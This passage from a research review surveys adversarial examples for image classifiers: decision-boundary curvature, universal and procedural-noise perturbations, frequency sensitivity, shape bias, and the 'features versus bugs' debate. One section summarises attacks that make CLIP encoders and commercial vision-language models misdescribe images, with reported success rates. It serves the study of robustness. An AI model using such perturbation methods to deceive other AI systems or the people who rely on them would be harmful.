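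Curvature supplies another part. Imagine an image inside a pipe, close to the wall. A step along the pipe never reaches the wall, but a sideways step soon does, whether it goes left or right, because the wall curves round. If the pipe has radius R and the image is at distance r from the wall, a step parallel to the nearest piece of wall gets out after a length of

√(2Rr − r²).

The more sharply the network's decision boundary curves, the shorter the step needed to cross it. If the boundary curves in the same directions around many images, a step in one of those directions will change the label the network gives to most of them.

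### The directions a network uses to classify

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, studied what these curved directions do when a network is used normally. For each class, they used DeepFool to move images of other classes to the boundary of that class, measured the boundary's curvature there and averaged the results. They then added multiples of the most curved directions to images and recorded how the class scores changed.

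One direction for a CIFAR-10 network is a faint diamond-shaped striping. Adding it to a picture of a deer makes the network answer "frog", and the same happens with most other pictures. Subtracting it often has much the same effect as adding it, as the pipe would suggest. The curve that relates the strength of the pattern to the frog score also keeps nearly the same shape from image to image and only moves up or down. The score therefore behaves roughly like a sum,

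score(x) ≈ G(amount of the pattern in x) + H(everything else in x),

so the effect of the pattern hardly depends on the picture underneath. Other directions push images out of a class in the same way, and directions in which the boundary is flat have almost no effect.

The networks also rely on the curved directions to classify images correctly. When Jetley and colleagues kept only the image components along a fairly small number of the most curved directions, the networks often classified the images nearly as well as before. The flattest directions were of little use. Perturbations from DeepFool, FGSM and the universal method lay largely in the subspaces most useful for classification. DeepFool needed much larger perturbations when it was confined to other subspaces.

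On MNIST and CIFAR images, the DeepFool attack needed the smallest perturbations in the subspaces that held most of the image content. This fits poorly with the simplest form of boundary tilting, in which networks are most vulnerable along directions where natural images hardly vary.

It also casts doubt on defences that discard the vulnerable directions. Jetley and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs from 227 pixels a side to 100 and enlarged them again before passing them to AlexNet. DeepFool perturbations made for the original network then changed only 42% of its answers, down from 100%, but the resizing also lowered accuracy from 57.8% to 48.1%. Perturbations ten times as long, still only about 1.5% of the length of the image, changed 88% of the answers. An attacker who takes the resizing into account can also compute new perturbations in the remaining directions.

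Jetley and colleagues conclude that accuracy and vulnerability are "two sides of the same coin", and that a real remedy requires using features more insightfully. Their experiments support this for networks that are already trained, because blocking the sensitive directions also removes information the network needs. But they studied convolutional networks trained in the ordinary way. Different training might lead the same architecture to depend on other directions, or to respond less strongly to the same ones, so the result does not by itself show that a new architecture is needed.

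### Patterns from the early layers

If the shared directions belong to the network and not to particular photographs, an attacker should be able to find them with very little data. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, ignored the labels altogether and tried to disturb a hidden layer. The layer's Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to the pixels. For a small v, the outputs change by approximately J(x)v, so they looked for the v that maximises

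Σ ‖J(x)v‖_q^q over a batch of images, subject to ‖v‖∞ = 10,

usually with q = 10. The solution is a generalised singular vector of the stacked Jacobians. FGSM is the special case with a single image and the loss in place of the layer.

With 64 images, this method produced patterns that changed 60% of VGG-19's answers on 50,000 photographs, 52% of VGG-16's and 44% of ResNet-50's. With 16 images, it changed 56% of VGG-19's answers. The pattern made for VGG-19 changed more answers on the other two networks than the patterns made for them, with 60% on VGG-16 and 47% on ResNet-50.

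Attacking layers near the input generally gave the most effective patterns. In ResNet-50, the pattern for the first layer fooled the network on 44% of images, while one for a layer near the output fooled it on 34%, even though the attack changed that later layer's outputs more than twice as much. The successful patterns are full of edges, and Khrulkov and Oseledets noticed that they resemble the images that most excite edge-detecting units in the first layers of another network.

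Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, made their patterns without using the network's weights or any images. They used procedural noise, which computer graphics artists use to draw textures such as marble or cloud. Perlin noise blends random gradients placed on a grid, and a sine function can turn the result into winding bands. Gabor noise scatters many copies of a small striped blob across the picture. Four numbers determine the general look of each kind.

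With a budget of 16 brightness levels, they tried 1,000 random patterns of each kind on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. On the Inception v3 network, the median Perlin pattern raised the error rate from 22% to 58%, and the median Gabor pattern raised it to 49%. Noise with a random sign at every value, and the same budget, raised it only to 27%. One Perlin pattern did well against every network:

| Network | Error on original images | Error with the pattern |
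|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% |

These error rates are not directly comparable with fooling rates, because they include images that the network misclassified before the pattern was added. The budget is also larger than the 10 levels in the earlier work. Co and colleagues acknowledge that some patterns are more visible than others at the same ℓ∞ size.

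Both constructions suggest that the problem starts in the early layers. Convolutional networks trained on photographs learn first-layer filters that look much like the striped blobs in Gabor noise, and they apply each filter at every position. A texture of stripes and edges can therefore activate the same filters across the whole image, whatever the image shows, and the result feeds into every later layer. Networks that learn similar edge detectors would then fail on the same textures. An early-layer cause also fits the observation that most procedural patterns do not favour one wrong class. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns, the most common wrong label accounted for no more than a tenth of the images.

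However, much of this evidence rests on resemblance. Khrulkov and Oseledets proposed a training penalty on the Jacobians of early layers, which would have tested the idea directly, but left it for later work. Their networks and those of Co and colleagues were also all convolutional and trained on ImageNet, so neither study shows whether the weakness comes from the filters' design or from what the filters learned.

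### CLIP and vision-language models

Newer systems differ in both respects. CLIP, a training method that OpenAI introduced in 2021, uses images and captions from the web. It trains an image encoder and a text encoder to produce similar vectors for an image and its caption. The trained pair can classify a picture by finding the label whose vector is closest to the picture's. Many CLIP image encoders are vision transformers. Many large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, use such an encoder to turn the picture into input for a language model.

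Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for one pattern that would disrupt all of these. They optimised it against a pool of up to 64 public CLIP encoders, focusing at each step on the ones it fooled least. The pattern could change each pixel value by at most 12 brightness levels. They then tested it on nine encoders outside the pool. They measured success as the share of the original performance that the pattern destroys, so a fall in accuracy from 70% to 35% counts as 50%.

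The pattern removed 63.4% of the encoders' accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 75.6% on eight image collections. A pattern made with a single encoder removed 48.4% on average. Four vision-language models were less affected. On a standard captioning test, BLIP2 lost 64% of its score, OpenFlamingo-3B lost 53%, and LLaVA-7B and MiniGPT-4 lost just under 30% each. MiniGPT-4 lost only 4% on one set of questions about photographs.

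Vision transformers are thus vulnerable to universal patterns too, but architecture affects transfer. Huang and colleagues found that patterns made with convolutional encoders worked poorly against transformers, while patterns made with transformers transferred to convolutional encoders. Training data also affects how the patterns look. Encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures gave patterns that resemble such pictures, and most of the others gave patterns that look to people like buildings mixed with bits of nonsense text. CLIP encoders represent some of these "buildings" as unrelated things, such as cheese.

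Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, took on the harder task of finding a single pattern that makes a commercial model describe any picture as though it showed a chosen target, such as a cat. Because these models are closed, they had to develop the pattern on public encoders and rely on it transferring. With a budget of 16 levels, their method's success rate on new images was 23.7 percentage points higher on GPT-4o and 19.9 points higher on Gemini 2.0 than that of the strongest earlier universal method.

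Attacks that make a new perturbation for each image have fooled more recent models. In one example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all describe an altered picture of a panda as a dog. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, using 1,000 pairs of source and target images per model. These results show that perturbations still transfer across companies and model generations, but not whether a single fixed pattern would work as well.

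### Has scale helped?

Larger encoders seem harder to fool. Huang and colleagues' method selects encoders that the pattern has not yet fooled, and those it selected most often included very large vision transformers trained on huge collections of images. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which alters both pictures and their captions, found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models. But in the same tests, size made little difference between two versions of the open model Qwen2.5-VL. One attack succeeded on 64.7% of pairs against the version with 3 billion parameters and on 66.6% against the version with 7 billion.

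Much larger models are also vulnerable. The per-image attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) remained effective on open models with 72 and 78 billion parameters. It succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on its successor, Claude 4.7. We can learn little about the effect of scale by comparing commercial versions, because a new version may also use different training data or prepare images differently.

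Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, separates the effect of encoder size from that of training more directly by comparing vision encoders that had already been adversarially trained. Encoders that had large-scale adversarial training on images and text together made the complete vision-language model robust, but a large encoder adversarially trained on images alone did not bring the same benefit.

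## Which spatial frequencies and image cues are networks sensitive to?

Many universal patterns consist of stripes, bands and edges, and procedural noise can produce them without any knowledge of the network. Researchers break perturbations into waves of different spatial frequencies to find out which stripe widths are most harmful. Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and shade, and high frequencies carry fine detail. A common explanation is that adversarial perturbations are only high-frequency noise that networks pick up and people overlook. If so, blurring every image before classifying it might stop them.

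### A single wave

In one colour channel of an image N pixels wide and N pixels high, a wave changes the pixel in column a and row b by

δ(a, b) = A cos(2π(ua + vb)/N + φ).

Here u and v are the numbers of cycles across and down the image, A is the strength of the wave, and φ sets the position of the stripes. An image 224 pixels wide fits at most 112 cycles across, because each cycle needs at least two pixels. Such a wave is a purely non-local perturbation because it changes nearly every pixel, each by at most A. Its Euclidean length is about AN/√2.

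The Fourier transform expresses any image as a sum of sine waves. A pattern of smooth, evenly spaced stripes across the whole image is a single wave, whereas a change to one pixel is a mixture of all frequencies in equal strength.

The Fourier transform can also be applied to the gradient. Adding a faint wave to the image changes the loss in proportion to the gradient's component at that wave's frequency, just as a small change to one pixel changes the loss in proportion to that pixel's entry in the gradient. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, used this to measure sensitivity and found that vision models are consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depend on the dataset, training method and architecture.

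### Heat maps of sensitivity

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured a network's error rate on test images altered by a single wave. For each pair of frequencies (u, v), they made a wave of fixed Euclidean length and randomly added it to or subtracted it from the images. They plotted the error rates as a heat map with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

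For CIFAR-10, the wave had an ℓ2 length of 4 in each colour channel, so it changed pixels by up to about 45 brightness levels out of 255, far above the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8. The wave was also not fitted to the image, so the heat map shows how a network performs on average under visible stripes, not in the worst case.

Yin and colleagues tested how noise at different spatial frequencies affected three networks: one trained ordinarily, one trained adversarially, and one trained on images with random Gaussian noise. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two were much more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the lowest ones. When the noise contained only the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

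The same exchange shows up with everyday image damage. This table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the three CIFAR-10 networks on damaged test images, averaged over five levels of severity:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise in training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96 | 94 | 87 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 69 |
| Gaussian blur | 73 | 79 | 82 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 |
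| Changed contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 |

Noise and blur alter relatively more of the fine detail (the high frequencies), while fog and contrast changes mostly alter the low frequencies. Yin and colleagues suggest that training on noisy images and adversarial training both lead a network to ignore high frequencies and depend more on low ones. Because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, a network loses fairly little information by ignoring the high ones and would lose much more by ignoring the low ones.

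However, an image corruption's frequency content does not fully predict whether a network will be robust to it. In the same study, training a network on random noise with the frequency content of fog made it more robust to low-frequency waves, as expected, but reduced its accuracy in the thickest fog from 74% to 46%. The fog and the noise contain similar amounts of each frequency but arrange them differently, and the network had learned to handle only the noise's arrangement.

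### Are the perturbations merely high-frequency noise?

The best argument for the high-frequency explanation is that networks use detail that people can hardly see. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency part, with waves of up to 12 cycles, and a high-frequency part with the rest. For some pictures, a ResNet-18 labelled the faint high-frequency part correctly and the low-frequency part incorrectly, even though the low-frequency part looked almost identical to the original.

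They derive a conflict between accuracy and robustness from such cases. Suppose that people judge an image only by its low frequencies, and that removing the high ones changes the network's answer. If the attacker's budget exceeds the size of the part removed, the network cannot be both correct and robust on that image. The reasoning is sound, but removing all the fine detail may require a much larger budget than most tests allow.

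Networks can evidently learn to classify images from fine detail alone, but what they learn may not carry over to images that also contain coarse content. Wang and colleagues trained networks on either the low-frequency or the high-frequency part of each image, then tested them on whole images. Training on the low-frequency part gave 75% accuracy, while training on the high-frequency part gave 10%, which is chance for ten classes. Yin and colleagues kept only high-frequency detail in both the training and test images, and reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet even though that detail was nearly invisible.

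Adversarial perturbations don't have to be high-frequency. Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations for an ordinary network were spread about evenly over all the waves in the image. An even spread looks like fine noise because there are more fine waves than coarse ones. About four-fifths of the waves in a square image have more than half the highest frequency possible across its width. Perturbations for the adversarially trained network had mostly low frequencies, much as photographs do.

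*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) showed that attacks can also succeed when they change only the low-frequency part of an image. This restriction helps an attacker who can only query the network, because there are fewer directions to search. The result left open whether low frequencies were especially effective or whether any smaller search space would have helped.

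Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether low-frequency attacks work better against a set of ImageNet defences only because they search a smaller space. At each step of the attack, they used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a relative of the Fourier transform that uses only cosine waves, to delete every component outside a chosen set. One setting kept only 18% of the components. They compared low, middle, high and randomly chosen frequencies, and the low ones always worked best, so the smaller search space does not explain the advantage.

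The attacks targeted the four best defences from a 2017 competition, each of which cleaned or distorted the image before passing it to adversarially trained networks. Attacks restricted to low frequencies succeeded far more often against these defences than unrestricted ones did. The winning defence used a trained denoiser, but low-frequency attacks succeeded as often with the denoiser as without it. Against an undefended network, the restriction made attacks weaker. The defences made high-frequency attacks harder but left the network about as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as an undefended one.

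Sharma and colleagues allowed changes of 16 brightness levels, and the low-frequency perturbations were visible at that size. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, later allowed changes of only 4 levels and found that people could not see low-frequency perturbations on larger images. Networks can therefore be vulnerable to low-frequency attacks that people would not notice.

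### The vulnerable band follows the data

Sharma and colleagues' result did not carry over to CIFAR-10, and this turned out to be part of a wider pattern. Maiya and colleagues restricted PGD to chosen frequencies by replacing its usual step with

δ = α · sign( D⁻¹[ D(∇ₓL) ⊙ M ] ),

where D is the DCT, M is a mask that keeps the chosen components and sets the rest to zero, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. (Taking the sign lets some energy leak into other frequencies, so the restriction is only approximate under an ℓ∞ budget.) On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the attacks worked best at high frequencies. On ImageNet and on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of it, they worked best at low to middle frequencies. The difference remained when the researchers used another convolutional architecture and when they shrank the larger images.

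The datasets also differ in how much learning depends on coarse content. Maiya and colleagues randomly removed 90% of the components in the lowest quarter of the spectrum from images, then trained networks on them. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on Tiny ImageNet and 35 on ImageNet.

This seems to conflict with Yin and colleagues' finding that an ImageNet network was sensitive at all but the lowest frequencies. But their heat map covers only frequencies up to 31 cycles in each direction, out of a possible 112, so even the highest frequencies it shows are in the lower part of the full range.

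Accounts of CIFAR-10 differ. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found CIFAR-10 networks vulnerable to both low- and high-frequency perturbations, and concluded that the frequencies a network is vulnerable to depend on the model as well as the dataset. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) still describes the high- and low-frequency findings as contradictory.

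The clearest test of cause is in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020). They used a version of DeepFool confined to one frequency band at a time to measure a network's margin in each band, meaning the length of the shortest perturbation within that band that changes the label. The margins of MNIST and ImageNet networks were small at low frequencies and large at high ones, while those of CIFAR-10 networks were fairly even across frequencies.

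The researchers then swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks of the same design. The swap makes a photograph unrecognisable to a person but preserves its information. On MNIST and ImageNet, the vulnerable band moved with the information to the other end of the spectrum, whereas it would have stayed in place if the architecture determined it. The new margins were not an exact mirror image of the old ones.

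In another experiment, a network trained on CIFAR-10 images without their high frequencies became almost insensitive to high-frequency changes and still reached about 90% accuracy on ordinary test images. A network seems to build decision boundaries only in directions where it has found information that helps separate the classes.

This is strong evidence that convolutional design alone does not determine which frequencies a network is vulnerable to. A different architecture that learned to use the same information might be vulnerable in the same frequency band. Architecture may still affect how strongly a network uses each band. In tests of four convolutional designs on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that ResNet depended less on high frequencies than its predecessors did.

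When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, the training perturbations had almost all their energy at low frequencies, but the margin grew most at high frequencies. Shifting the training images slightly in one set of directions had made the network ignore information in others. We therefore can't identify a network's weakest frequencies after training just from which ones the training perturbations left out.

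Maiya and colleagues shifted the attacks used in training towards low frequencies. On ImageNet, this raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, but robustness fell steeply when the weighting towards low frequencies became extreme. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose a little and then collapsed, because high frequencies matter more there.

### Why blurring and JPEG compression are no cure

Blurring weakens high frequencies and JPEG compression discards much of the fine detail, so either may destroy a given perturbation that depends on that detail. But the network behind the filter is still sensitive to the frequencies that get through. Yin and colleagues found that an ordinary network lacked robustness at every frequency except perhaps the very lowest. An attacker can therefore search for a perturbation among the remaining frequencies. The competition defences, including a smoothing filter,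 failed in this way.

Filtering also reduces accuracy on clean images. When Yin and colleagues trained networks with a filter that removed high frequencies from every input, clean accuracy fell from 96% to 92% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 71% on ImageNet. Accuracy can fall much further when such a filter is added without retraining. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues gave low-frequency CIFAR-10 images to a network trained on ordinary ones, its accuracy was only 27%.

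Maiya and colleagues think that early successes with blurring and JPEG compression misled researchers. Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, where high frequencies matter, and researchers took the success of these filters as proof that high frequencies cause adversarial vulnerability. They could not run the opposite test, removing low frequencies, because those also carry most of the information about the label.

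A single wave can be an effective attack. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues found waves that reduced accuracy below 10% while leaving the pictures recognisable. They changed pixels by up to about 39 brightness levels, so they are easy to see. Like the procedural patterns, these waves require no access to the network's gradients.

### Frequency channels in people and networks

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) compared people and networks using critical band masking, a method from hearing research. The experimenter adds noise in one frequency band at a time. If a little noise in a band ruins recognition, the observer must depend on that band.

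They converted ImageNet photographs to grey, reduced their contrast to 20% and added noise at up to four strengths in each of seven frequency bands. Each band was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted 1,100 of these images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. The people had unlimited time. For each band, the researchers found the noise strength at which accuracy dropped to 50%. They then fitted a bell curve to these thresholds to find the observer's channel, the range of frequencies on which recognition depends.

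The human channel was one octave wide, from about 28 to 56 cycles per image. People also use a channel of about this width to recognise letters. The networks' channels were wider, ranging from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer to 6 octaves for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose channel's highest frequency was about 63 times its lowest. Noise therefore impairs networks' recognition at frequencies where it hardly affects people.

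The results of Subramanian and colleagues count against their suggestion that narrowing a network's channel would make it more robust. Across all 76 networks, channel width did not predict accuracy under PGD. Among versions of ResNet-50 trained against progressively larger perturbations, the more robust ones had wider channels. Width, centre and peak sensitivity together accounted for 66% of the variation in robustness in that group. Adversarial training had made the networks harder to attack but less like people in their use of frequencies. The attack budget was very large, about 25 brightness levels, so most networks scored too poorly for the comparison to distinguish between them.

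In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by changing what networks learn. They began with networks that earlier researchers had trained to match human brain scans. The networks that had gained more robustness were also more sensitive in the human channel, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

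Shao and colleagues then trained other networks to favour the same channel without any brain data. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the positions of the waves outside the channel, so that only the chosen frequencies were informative. The networks came to depend more on the human channel, but their robustness to PGD fell, and it fell further when more images were scrambled. Training networks to favour low frequencies instead improved robustness modestly at most, even though it changed their use of frequencies far more than the brain data had. They infer that human-like frequency use is mostly a by-product of whatever made the brain-matched networks more robust.

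### Texture and shape

Spatial frequency only partly separates a cat's outline from the look of its fur. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues devised a more direct test using images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's shape filled with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of these images that an observer classifies by shape, and it is about 99% for people. When Subramanian and colleagues ran the test on their 76 networks, most scored between 10% and 20%, though vision transformers and some very large convolutional networks scored higher. They also cite earlier work finding that training data and image augmentation affect this bias more than architecture does.

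Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge showed how far purely local evidence can take a classifier. Their network scores small patches of an image separately and adds up the scores for each class:

score(class) = Σ s(class, patch), summed over all patches.

It ignores how the patches fit together, so it cannot use the overall shape of an object, and yet it classifies ImageNet photographs well. Small shifts in many patch scores add up, as they do in a linear classifier, so a restriction to local evidence probably offers little protection from non-local perturbations. (The restriction is more useful against an adversarial patch, which can reach only a few of the scores.)

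Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the usual reading of the conflict test. The test forces an observer to choose between two cues, so it shows which cue the observer favours but not how much the observer depends on each. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour and compared how well people and networks performed without it. Convolutional networks depended mainly on local shape, such as the outline of a small part. Modern training methods and newer architectures, including vision transformers, reduced this dependence considerably. Medical imaging models depended more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture.

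The two findings are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because networks seem to use local shape but make little use of global shape. Burgert and colleagues count an outline that fits within a small patch as shape, but a classifier that adds up evidence from patches can use that outline without information about the form of the whole object.

None of these studies shows that more shape bias makes a network adversarially robust. Geirhos and colleagues linked shape bias to better performance on distorted images, but those distortions were not optimized to make the network fail. In Subramanian and colleagues' data, networks with narrower frequency channels had more shape bias, but the adversarially trained networks were more robust when their channels were wider. Vision transformers are among the most shape-biased networks, yet faint universal patterns still disrupt the ones in CLIP.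 To settle the question, researchers would have to train networks that differ only in shape bias and test each against strong attacks.

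## What do the perturbations show about the features a network has learned?

We cannot tell from a perturbation's frequencies alone whether it carries information about the label. According to one account, it often does, because networks learn faint patterns that help them classify ordinary images, and an attacker reverses those patterns. According to another, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and an attacker can use one to disturb another.

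### Useful features that are not robust

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute much of the vulnerability to faint patterns that predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. For two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

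E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the worst perturbation within the budget:

E[ minimum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature, in this sense, predicts the label but no longer does so reliably once an attacker has made small changes to the image. Suppose that images in one class are 0.3 brighter than mid-grey and carry a faint checkerboard of strength 0.01, while images in the other class are 0.3 darker and carry the reverse checkerboard. Brightness and checkerboard both predict the label. An attacker who can change each value by up to 0.031 can reverse the checkerboard but barely change the difference in brightness.

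Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simplified problem in which each class has a normal distribution, and it shows why making a network more robust might reduce its accuracy. For example, suppose one feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1, and a second, independent feature averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.01. The two are equally informative, because each average is one standard deviation from zero. The most accurate classifier divides each average by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. It is right 92% of the time, but a typical image is 0.2 from the boundary. A classifier that ignores the second feature is right 84% of the time, and a typical image is 1 from its boundary. In this model, adversarial training learns the correct averages but inflates the variances, which reduces the weight of the second feature most.

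The more accurate boundary tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary, much like the boundary Tanay and Griffin described. They attributed that tilt to overfitting, but here the direction carries real information, so more training data would not remove the tilt.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set in which every label looks wrong. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, used PGD to push each training image towards another class, and relabelled the image as that class. They limited each change to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, or about 2.3 brightness levels per value, so a bird relabelled "cat" still looked like a bird. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

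In one version they chose the new class at random. In the other they followed a fixed rule, so that every bird became a "cat" and every cat a "deer". They repeated both with Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animals into nine classes. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images, in per cent:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
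| Perturbed and relabelled at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed and relabelled by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The fixed rule is the stricter test, because a network that learned from what people can see would call birds "cats" and get nearly every test image wrong. The new network classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, more than four times chance, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the class they were aimed at.

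Ilyas and colleagues then tried to remove the non-robust features. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, altered a different, randomly chosen image until the network's last hidden layer responded to both in the same way. The altered image received the first image's label. Features that the robust network uses therefore still predicted the label, while anything else left in the picture came from an unrelated image. As a control, they made a second set of images in the same way with an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on each set without any attacks:

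| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing the training images was enough to make a new network somewhat robust, even when its architecture differed from that of the network used to shape the images. But at the larger perturbation budget, this recovered less than a third of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. The method also still requires adversarial training, because an adversarially trained network had to select the features.

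If different networks learn the same faint patterns, a perturbation made for one should also fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images relabelled by the fixed rule. The architectures that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by perturbations made for the original network. Architecture seems to affect how readily a network learns these features, although all five learned some of them.

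### Perturbations that carry no useful feature

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several replies, which Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered in *Discussion and Author Responses*. Gabriel Goh pointed out that random relabelling lets robust features leak into the training set. Random labels make a feature such as "looks like a cat" useless, but pushing each image slightly towards its new label makes the feature slightly useful again, so a network can learn from it. Engstrom and colleagues agree that this can happen and say they designed the fixed rule partly to prevent it. The 43.7% from the fixed rule is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% from random relabelling.

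In another reply, Eric Wallace suggested that the relabelled images might merely pass on what the first network had learned. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this description but did not see it as an objection. If the first network's sensitive features had been useless on ordinary images, a second network that inherited them would have been useless too.

The most serious challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who constructed perturbations without useful features. He attacked a ResNet18, f, while using ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, as a check. For an image with correct label y and target class t, his attack minimises

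L(f, x, t) + the average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y).

The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the right one. Any change that would make the image look more like class t to networks in general therefore counts against the attacker. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with a new network, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness levels:

| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
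|---|---|---|
| Fools the network under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Transfers to a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the relabelled images: correct answers on clean images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After the same training: answers that follow the visible content and the wrong labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

His perturbations fooled their target almost every time, but they almost never transferred to other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that the lack of transfer supports their explanation of why adversarial examples transfer. Both points are fair, but the result also means that removing every non-robust feature from the data would not necessarily make a network safe. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also separates examples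 that rely on useful features from those that don't, and uses the term "adversarial bugs" for samples that exploit weaknesses specific to one set of weights.

The left-hand column of the table also qualifies the original claim by Engstrom and colleagues that their networks learned the faint patterns in preference to the visible ones. In Nakkiran's run with ordinary PGD, more answers followed the visible content. With an ℓ2 attack, slightly more followed the faint patterns (33.2% versus 27.3%), so the preference seems to depend on the details of the attack.

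Nakkiran also built a problem that he argues has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including those with wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust if he stopped training after one pass through the data. As in Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white problem, the vulnerability came from fitting noise.

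He also objects to the formal definition. Adding a useless, fragile pattern that hardly varies in real images to a robust feature produces a sum that still predicts the label but that an attacker can reverse. The sum therefore counts as a useful non-robust feature, even though its useful part is robust. Every dataset has non-robust features of this kind, so we learn little about any particular dataset from the definition. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows such combinations, but point out that their experiment rules them out. An attack on the combined feature would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on the relabelled images would fail on clean ones.

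### Are they useful for anything besides predicting labels?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ask whether a pattern counts as a feature if it is useful only for predicting labels. They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by the image-matching method and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary supervised learning. The other three were self-supervised, so the networks learned from images without labels, either by recognising two altered versions of one picture as a pair, by filling in missing patches, or by removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned.

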